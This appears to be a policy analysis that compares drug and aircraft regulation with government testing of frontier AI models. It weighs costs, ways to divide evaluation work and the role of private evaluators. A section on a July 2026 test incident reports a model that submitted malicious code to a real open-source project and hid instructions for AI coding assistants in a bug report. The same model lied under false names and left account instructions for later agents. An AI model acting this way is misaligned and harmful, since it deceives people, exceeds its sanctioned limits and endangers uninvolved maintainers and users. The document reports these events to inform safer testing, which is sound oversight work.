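For West Germany and Britain, the thalidomide case shows the value of having a drug regulator at all, rather than the value of adding a second one, because both countries had hardly any drug regulation at the time. According to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, the absence of effective drug laws and oversight partly explains the scale of the disaster there, which affected about 5,000 children. In Britain, a manufacturer could sell any drug "without having to satisfy any independent body", as the politician Richard Crossman said in 1963 (quoted by Social Audit).

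Canada is a better test because its health department approved the drug in April 1961, while Kelsey was still withholding American approval. The company and brand name were the same as in the American application, according to *The Canadian Tragedy*, an account by the Canadian victims' association, TVAC. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Thalidomide in Canada* reports that sales continued until March 1962, three months after the drug was withdrawn in West Germany and Britain, and that more than 100 Canadian children were born with defects. Kelsey's caution did not protect these children, since one regulator's doubts help another country only if that country hears of them and acts.

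The American refusal to approve thalidomide didn't keep it from every patient either. Richardson-Merrell had already sent doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called clinical trials, and they reached about 20,000 patients, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Seventeen of the women who took them while pregnant reported having deformed babies. Canada, with about a tenth of the American population, had about six times as many known cases.

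Another American company may have had a warning years earlier. Smith, Kline and French tested thalidomide in 1958 and decided not to sell it, partly because two women in its tests had deformed babies, according to The Conversation's *We need answers to the thalidomide tragedy to ensure drug safety today*. A regulator could have used that result only if the company had shared it.

### How often do American and European drug regulators disagree?

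Kashoki and colleagues, officials at the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs between 2014 and 2016. The first decisions matched in 91 percent of cases. Agreement rose to 98 percent after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination, according to Paquet's summary of the study.

Brennan (2019) reports in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* that the FDA at first turned down eight drugs that EMA approved, and EMA at first turned down one that the FDA approved. In the end, the agencies disagreed on only two drugs, ataluren (for muscular dystrophy) and corifollitropin alfa (for fertility), which EMA approved and the FDA did not.

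Much of this agreement could occur by chance, because regulators approve most of the applications that reach a decision. If each agency approved 90 percent of applications at random, the two would still agree on 82 percent. They agree much less often when the decision is closer. From 2016 to 2020, companies made 151 requests to both agencies for special programmes that speed up promising drugs. The agencies gave the same answer to 93 of them, or 62 percent, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation. If each agency had decided by coin toss, they would have agreed on about 50 percent.

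According to EMA, agencies disagreed over new drugs most often because they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because the clinical data differed. In a later case, the FDA and EMA drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The FDA approved a sickle cell drug because patients in a trial went to hospital less often, but EMA's experts decided that the main study had not shown this.

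Other disagreements were mostly a matter of timing. When the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, it had usually received extra data that the EMA had already seen during its first review. Kashoki and colleagues also found that the two agencies raised very similar scientific questions about the same applications. A count of first refusals would therefore exaggerate how often one agency noticed a problem that the other had missed.

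A missing approval is even weaker evidence of a problem. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, examined 814 American approvals of drugs for rare diseases. EMA had not authorised 271 of these uses by the end of 2023, but it had refused only nine of them. Ding and colleagues concluded that companies had never applied to EMA for most of the others, perhaps because they expected too little profit in Europe.

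### Which refusals proved right?

Kashoki and colleagues compared decisions, not what later happened to patients, so their study cannot show how often a refusal was correct. Of the two drugs on which the agencies still disagreed, ataluren has the clearer outcome. The EU gave it conditional approval in 2014 (Smith, 2024, *PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna misses European regulatory hurdle again*). Ten years later, EMA's experts recommended against renewing it because its effectiveness had still not been confirmed (EMA, *Translarna*), so the FDA's refusal had been sound. Meanwhile, treatment cost more than €200,000 a year (*The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*).

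Neither agency is always stricter. Endpoints News' *The FDA and the EMA go their separate ways on DMD* describes the reverse case, in which the EMA's experts rejected eteplirsen, another drug for muscular dystrophy, two years after the FDA approved it. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compares decisions on 21 uses of cancer drugs backed by thin evidence. The EMA withheld approval from four and the FDA from one.

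Regulators sometimes reverse a refusal. EMA's experts rejected the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi in July 2024, then recommended it after the makers appealed, according to PharmaVoice. A reversal doesn't prove that the refusal was a mistake, because the company may have returned with better evidence or asked for a narrower use. There are too few settled cases to calculate how often the stricter agency is right.

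Drug regulators also differ in what they tell the public after approval. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* counts 95 safety warnings and withdrawals in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Spain. Only 20 came from all four national regulators, and 16 came from only one. A doctor who read all four regulators' notices would have learned of dangers that some of them never announced. The gain is in disclosure and not necessarily in detection, because some of the regulators that issued no notice may have known of the dangers too.

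### What does a second drug review cost?

A second review delays good drugs as well as bad ones. Between 2003 and 2016, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved the same 73 cancer drugs, and 71 of them reached American patients first. The median review took 183 days at the FDA and 356 at the EMA, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Comparison of FDA and EMA review of oncology drugs*. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports that American approval of breast cancer drugs came a median of 363 days earlier.

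The gap seems much smaller in a broader sample. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* finds that the EMA approved drugs only about a month later than the FDA on average, among drugs both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023. But that comparison subtracts calendar years, so it is imprecise.

Companies cause part of the delay by applying to Europe later. The wait often lets the EMA see additional trials or longer follow-up of the same patients, and in those cases it was more likely than the FDA to give a full approval or allow a wider use. The second reviewer has this advantage because it reviews later, which has little to do with belonging to another government.

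Suppose a second agency stops two bad drugs out of 107 and delays the other 105, all of them good, by a year. For the second review to do more good than harm, each bad drug would have to do more than about 52 times as much harm as an average good drug does good in that year. Thalidomide would easily have done that much harm, but an expensive drug that merely doesn't work might not.

A regulator could avoid some of this delay by recognising another's decision. National Academies researchers point out that separate applications and different data requirements can force companies to run extra trials, which raises costs and slows patients' access. Recognising another regulator's inspections saves work more directly, because a factory that supplies two markets needs one visit instead of two.

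A regulator doesn't save time merely by agreeing with another regulator. *FDA first to global follow-on* examines 18 cancer drug approvals in Australia that followed fast approvals by the American FDA. In five, the Australian regulator agreed with the FDA on every point compared, but those reviews took a median of 394 days, against 382 for the rest. Australia would have saved time only by skipping part of its own review.

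### The Boeing 737 MAX before the crashes

Aircraft regulators repeat only part of each other's reviews. The maker's home state certifies a new design, and other states then validate the certificate by checking selected parts. Boeing's home regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies its aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates them for Europe under an agreement in force since 2011.

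Boeing applied to both agencies in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, and both approved it in March 2017, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

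The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees. After the crashes, it set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe and elsewhere. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that the employees acting for the FAA had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

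Boeing also did not give the FAA full details of when MCAS would act and how far it could push the nose down, as AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* explains. The German broadcaster DW adds that Boeing changed the design along the way and communicated the changes poorly. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports the panel's view that the amount of delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the FAA is involved enough.

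EASA's validation didn't catch the problem. Its team concentrated on the new features pointed out to it, unfamiliar questions of compliance, and differences between European and American rules. It looked closely at the engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers, and the cockpit displays. EASA says nobody adequately presented MCAS to it as new or critical. EASA had an obvious interest in blaming others, but its account fits the panel's finding that the FAA had also received a poor description of MCAS.

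A lack of information doesn't explain everything EASA missed. Before approving the aircraft in its first review, EASA had also examined how Boeing applied the rules on electrical wiring and how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings. After the crashes, investigators found that wires controlling the tail were too close together to meet those rules, and simulator tests showed that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do.

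The agreement with the United States had also weakened European scrutiny. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that it had gradually reduced European involvement in projects approved by the FAA, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The arrangement saved work for years, and its drawback became clear only when the first regulator, the FAA, failed.

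### Grounding and return

After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to revise their instructions to pilots, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, and a second one crashed on 10 March 2019. China ordered its airlines to stop using it on 11 March, Europe followed on 12 March, and Canada and the United States acted on 13 March. Some regulators outside the host state therefore protected their passengers up to two days sooner than the FAA did, but only after both crashes.

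According to Wings Magazine, EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, Boeing had to make design changes that EASA approved, EASA had to finish its own wider review of the design, and pilots needed proper training. The required design changes included new flight control software and separated wiring.

EASA's own pilots flew the simulator, and some results differed from the predictions in Boeing's documents. EASA also found that Boeing had not run suitable tests of how sensor failures affect certain approaches that require very precise navigation. EASA ran its own tests, found the results insufficient, and banned those approaches. The ban is the best evidence here that a second regulator's work added something. The discovery about the wiring is harder to credit to one agency, because EASA was working alongside American,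 Canadian and Brazilian regulators.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 Max fly again in November 2020, and Europe did so in January 2021, after Brazil and Canada, according to Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021). The European review therefore delayed airlines by about two months beyond the FAA's 20-month grounding.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

The biggest difference between these regulators and UK AISI is legal power. Kelsey could wait for better evidence because Richardson-Merrell couldn't sell the drug without her approval, and EASA could make Boeing change the aircraft. UK AISI can only persuade a developer or publish its results. It can still take missing evidence seriously, as Kelsey did, by reporting what it couldn't test as a finding, as it did with GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

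Legal power to block a product's general release may also not stop it from reaching people earlier, and this limit would apply to AI. Thalidomide reached thousands of Americans as trial samples, and a developer can likewise give a powerful model to selected organisations before wider release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

AI testers depend less on the maker's data than drug and aircraft regulators do. Drug agencies mostly review trials the company paid for, and both aircraft regulators relied on Boeing's description of MCAS. An AI institute can question the model itself, so a misleading report from the developer need not cause several institutes to miss the same problem. But an institute loses this advantage if it tests only what the developer or the first institute presents as new or risky, as EASA did. UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on outside projects because it had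 designed its own scenario. A second institute should therefore choose at least some of what it tests without consulting the first.

EMA's standard drug review lasts about 349 days, including 120 when the review pauses while the company answers questions, according to *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026). Of the 31 failing applications that companies withdrew from EMA between 2021 and 2025, 20 lasted into or beyond the second round of questions. The American window for testing a frontier model is at most 30 days, which leaves little room for such exchanges. UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 came closer to a drug review.

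Drug and aircraft regulators also follow detailed, largely shared standards. AI institutes have only begun to agree on methods, so the 91 percent agreement rate between drug agencies can't predict how often two AI institutes would agree.

Shared standards can still spread mistakes. An accepted rule let Boeing keep an older style of cockpit warning system in the 737 MAX because the plane was based on earlier models, and EASA later found several weaknesses in that system. If AI institutes adopt the same tests, they will need a way to question those tests.

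AI resembles aircraft more than drugs in how much the product changes. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, and the changes are mostly in what people know about it. Boeing altered its MCAS flight-control software during certification, and AI developers retrain models and adjust safeguards while testers are still at work. A clean result from either government therefore applies only to the version it tested, and someone must decide what to retest after each later change.

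## What does repeated testing cost, and how can governments divide the work?

A second government's test of a frontier model probably costs a few million dollars, which is little for a rich state or a large AI company. If the second government has to wait for the first to finish, the delay can cost much more. Tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, models that UK AISI was testing attacked real people on the internet. Governments can save money by testing different things, checking a sample of each other's work or sharing software, though some of these methods make them more likely to miss a flaw.

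### What a second test costs

The British government has backed UK AISI with £360 million, while CAISI will get about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The £360 million must cover several years, because UK AISI's annual budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's. UK AISI tested about 16 models a year in 2024 and 2025. Even if it had spent $80 million a year on tests alone, each model would have cost about $5 million to test. The real figure is lower because the budget also pays for research and grants.

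Computing costs vary widely between tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to UK AISI's newest simulated network cost about $50. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost over $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimate is precise enough.

Developers don't seem to publish how much staff time government tests take. OpenAI staff met UK AISI about once a week in the summer of 2025 and repaired safeguards between meetings. Another institute with the same access would need its own meetings and technical help, often from the same engineers in the busy weeks before a release.

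Skilled evaluators are scarce too. UK AISI pays less than private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. If staff spend a month repeating an American test, they have a month less to design new tests.

Delay depends mostly on whether governments test one after the other or at the same time. If two governments each take 30 days, the total is 60 days in the first case and 30 in the second. In September 2026, the White House asked Britain to wait for the American review, which would have made the tests sequential. A second test can also be fast. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

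Each extra tester is another place from which access to a model, its test results or a working jailbreak could leak. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a chain of breaches at other companies. If each institute had an independent 1 percent chance of a leak per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak among the ten members of the International Network would be almost 10 percent.

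Testing can also expose information about the testers to the model. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute had taken countermeasures beforehand.

### What companies object to

In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection is reasonable if ten governments each want to run the same test. But Meta still hadn't signed an agreement with CAISI in June 2026, so duplication abroad can't have been its only reason for holding back.

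The US government has since made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, which spares companies from dealing separately with each American agency. No equivalent body serves several countries together, and developers still negotiate access with each government.

Microsoft has taken a different approach from Clegg's. It signed agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI in May 2026 and plans to work with other institutes on shared priorities and methods through the Network, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Common methods would let a company prepare its model and documents once for several governments, even if each ran its own test.

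### The accident at UK AISI in July 2026

UK AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. It asked seven models to break in and find a protected piece of data, and ran the test 122 times. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against hacking were off.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alarm. Later that day, the institute cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

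AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, counts 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
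| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub for words related to its task and picked a project that had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a supposed crash fix that contained malicious code. It then wrote to both maintainers under false names and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the model denied it and used a second account to support the denial, timing that comment to look independent.

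A maintainer refused the change. A suspicious member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly control. UK AISI found no evidence that real harm occurred, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The ten runs are therefore not independent, so 9 out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

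The investigators found several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that there was no solution within the rules. But in other runs the model had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone or monitored the runs as they happened. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and not reconsidered it soon enough.

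The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the attacks were entirely unsurprising given open internet access and disabled filters. His criticism is fair, because UK AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and made an exception for the tests in which a model was most likely to attack something. The institute argues that real attackers also have internet access, so a test without it could understate what a model can do.

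UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months. By 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and they check that each task can be solved within the rules. The institute concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

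The pause was itself a major drawback. Because of it, UK AISI couldn't have run its riskiest hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released the model on 1 September, even with access to it.

### More testers, more accidents

Each additional institute that tests hacking with the safeguards off adds to the risk of such an accident. If two institutes had each run the same 122 attempts with the same weak controls, there would probably have been about twice as many attacks on outsiders.

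Private testers have had accidents too, some with worse results. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

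OpenAI reported a similar accident in a test by Irregular. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on test procedures, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. Each additional tester requires another agreement on procedures, which the two sides could misunderstand.

The accidents also taught evaluators that Mythos 5 could behave worse than Anthropic's own pre-release checks had shown. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, two days after the British alarm, and the public dates don't show who knew first. But UK AISI's experience led it to test GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, which put no outsiders at risk.

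Governments can reduce the risk by sharing safety rules as well as test results. In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use passwords that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's own safeguards. A new institute that starts with such rules should be safer than UK AISI was in July, though some risk will remain.

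### Five ways to divide the work

Two governments can divide the work in at least five ways, which the earlier invented example of 100 flaws helps compare. The host state's institute never tests for 10 of the flaws and finds 60 percent of the other 90. The second institute finds half of the flaws it tests for. If it repeats the host's whole programme, the repeat costs 100 units and the correlation between the two institutes' misses is 0.5.

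| Arrangement | Cost to the second government | New flaws found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | 100 | 7 | Finds mostly what the host found |
| Specialise in what the host leaves out | 20 | 5 | Doesn't check the host's work |
| Repeat a random quarter | 25 | 2 | Misses most individual flaws |
| Accept the host's result | 1 | 0 | Accepts the host's mistakes too |
| Share software but write private questions | 80 | 12 | A software error can affect both |

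In the last row, new questions reduce the correlation to 0.25. The detection figures come from the formula for two evaluators, but the costs are guesses. The ranking would change if new questions cost much more to write or if the host left out less.

Governments find the most problems for their money here by specialising, but the second government has to know what the host doesn't test. CAISI has published few of its evaluations. British officials may know what it leaves out through private contacts, but most other governments have to guess.

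Two governments could also split all the subjects and test each one only once, which would give each government about twice as much time per subject. In the example, the two institutes together find 68 percent of the flaws in the subjects they share, so splitting the work is better only if one institute with twice the time finds more than that alone. Such an improvement is plausible for tests that depend heavily on elicitation, but less likely if the institute keeps overlooking the same things.

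Repeating a sample of the host's tests finds few new flaws but can reveal bad testing. Suppose a scoring mistake affects 20 percent of the host's tests. If the second institute repeats ten tests chosen at random, it has an 89 percent chance of including at least one affected test (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The second institute should choose the sample itself, after the host has finished, because a host that knew which tests would be repeated could take more care with those and neglect the rest.

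Accepting another state's result costs almost nothing and causes no delay. This works best when the accepting government can see how the test was done and can still object, as drug regulators can when they recognise one another's factory inspections. But governments will be tempted to save money by accepting the American result, and if they all do, any mistake CAISI makes will affect all of them.

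Governments can combine these arrangements. Britain, for example, could accept routine American results, repeat a small surprise sample of the tests, and spend most of its effort on private questions and neglected risks. According to AISI, France's institute gives similar advice to evaluators with limited resources. It recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where those show signs of a problem.

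The Network's best practice guidance of July 2026 makes it easier for governments to divide the work. It explains how evaluators can keep results comparable, both when a model produces its answers and when testers score them, and which records they should keep. A second institute needs those records to repeat a sample of tests or to judge whether to accept a result. But the guidance doesn't divide subjects among the members or require them to accept each other's findings.

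Britain has also made two agreements of its own. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia's institute to work together on best practice and share research findings. In June it issued a joint statement with Germany, which belongs to the Network only through the EU, on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Both agreements could reduce duplication by giving the partners British methods and results, but UK AISI's summaries don't mention dividing up tests or recognising each other's results.

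### Shared software

Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, handles the routine parts of a test. It sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, manages long conversations and can have another model grade the answers. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect it to lower costs considerably for new testing firms. In June 2026, UK AISI released parts of its other research software as an Engineering Playbook.

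Shared software such as Inspect saves programming time, because a task written in London can run in Singapore or Washington with few changes. It also means that a difference in scores is less likely to come from the software, and that a developer has to connect its model to only one system.

But an error in shared software can affect everyone who uses it. Suppose any testing program has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault that hides a dangerous ability. If faults occur independently, two institutes that write their own programs have a 1 percent chance of both having such a fault, compared with 10 percent if they share one program.

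The Network's first joint exercise shows how this could happen. If the American and British institutes had also used Singapore's set-up, all three would probably have arrived at Singapore's mistaken mathematics score and taken their agreement as confirmation.

Anthropic's four accidents involved a similar dependence on one supplier. The same partner built every test in which they occurred, and mistaken internet connections affected tests of four models over several months.

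Popular software does have more people looking for its faults, and everyone who uses it benefits when a fault is fixed. The best compromise is probably to use Inspect for most tests and occasionally repeat a few important ones with different software and a different grader. Governments should also keep some questions private from each other as well as from the public, so that institutes can't copy mistakes from each other's tasks.

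### Could private evaluators provide the second look?

A private organisation might provide a second opinion more cheaply than another government. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, an American nonprofit, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

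OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months of work, or about $600,000 at an assumed $25,000 each. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

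One private team can also assess several companies at once, as METR did with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

Access during development may matter more than the lower price. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, and tests of the model alone cannot measure that monitoring. If Apollo is right, two governments that test only the finished model will both miss these risks, and an assessor inside the company would add more than a second government.

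Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it does this kind of work. The argument is still convincing for risks inside AI companies, but weaker for jailbreaks and help with biological weapons, which testers can look for in a finished model.

OpenAI's programme also offers less access than the company promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but agrees that their access falls short of the pledge.

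Critics also doubt that private evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An evaluator that sells its services to developers also has a financial reason not to offend them.

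Part of this criticism applies to governments too. Anthropic could deny UK AISI access to another model as easily as it could end METR's access. But UK AISI gets its budget from Parliament and would still exist if every developer refused to work with it.

Companies can also limit what private evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal, but readers had to trust its judgement without seeing most of the reasons for it. A second government with the same access could check that judgement privately, even if it couldn't publish the evidence either.

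Governments also have secret knowledge that private evaluators usually lack. In 2024 AISI gave this as a reason for state testing, and Microsoft made the same point when it signed its agreements in 2026. Secret knowledge matters most when testing for risks from weapons and from hacking by hostile states. METR or Apollo could test for deception or for attacks on open-source projects as well as a government could, because secret knowledge matters much less there.

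There are also few private evaluators. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, is investigating Anthropic's four accidents, and was due to review UK AISI's accident. If METR has a blind spot, it could affect all of this work. A private evaluator is therefore a good substitute for a second government where access inside a company matters most, but a poor one where the test needs secret information or funding independent of the industry.

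### When does a second test pay for itself?

A second test is worth its cost if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than everything it costs. In symbols, that is

q × g × f × H > C + d × D + a × A.

On the left, q is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, g is the added chance that the second institute finds it, f is the chance that the developer then fixes it in time, and H is the expected harm if nobody fixes it in time. On the right, C is the direct cost, d is the delay in days, D is the cost of each day of delay, a is the chance of an accident, and A is the harm an accident would do.

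Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that testing by a second institute raises the chance of finding the flaw by 8 percentage points, as it would with a correlation of 0.5, and that the developer fixes three in four of the flaws it hears about. The second test then has a 0.3 percent chance (0.05 × 0.08 × 0.75) of preventing the harm.

Suppose also that the test costs the institute $5 million and the developer $1 million, and carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. Without any delay, the total expected cost is $7 million. The test breaks even if the flaw would do about $2.3 billion of harm ($7 million divided by 0.003).

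H is an average over everything that might happen, including the possibility that nobody ever exploits the flaw. A flaw with a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster counts as $5 billion, which is enough to justify the test in this example.

Delay and the choice of test change the answer considerably. These cases assume that each day of delay costs $10 million:

| Second test | Chance of preventing the harm | Total cost | Break-even harm |
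|---|---|---|---|
| Same time as the first | 0.3% | $7 million | $2.3 billion |
| Ten days' delay | 0.3% | $107 million | $36 billion |
| Thirty days' delay | 0.3% | $307 million | $102 billion |
| Same time, with private questions | 0.5% | $7 million | $1.3 billion |
| Same time, only a neglected risk | 0.4% | $2 million | $0.5 billion |

The last row covers a serious flaw that the host never tests for, assuming a 1 percent chance that the flaw exists and a 50 percent chance that the second institute would find it if it does. Such a flaw is less likely, but testing for it has the lowest break-even point because the test is small and the host would have missed the flaw.

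The calculation includes harm and cost anywhere in the world, but a government may count only its own. If Britain paid the $5 million for the test, bore the $1 million accident risk and suffered 3 percent of the harm, a second test run at the same time as the first would break even for Britain only if the worldwide harm reached about $67 billion. Other countries would get most of the benefit without paying, so governments that want a British second opinion have a reason to share its cost.
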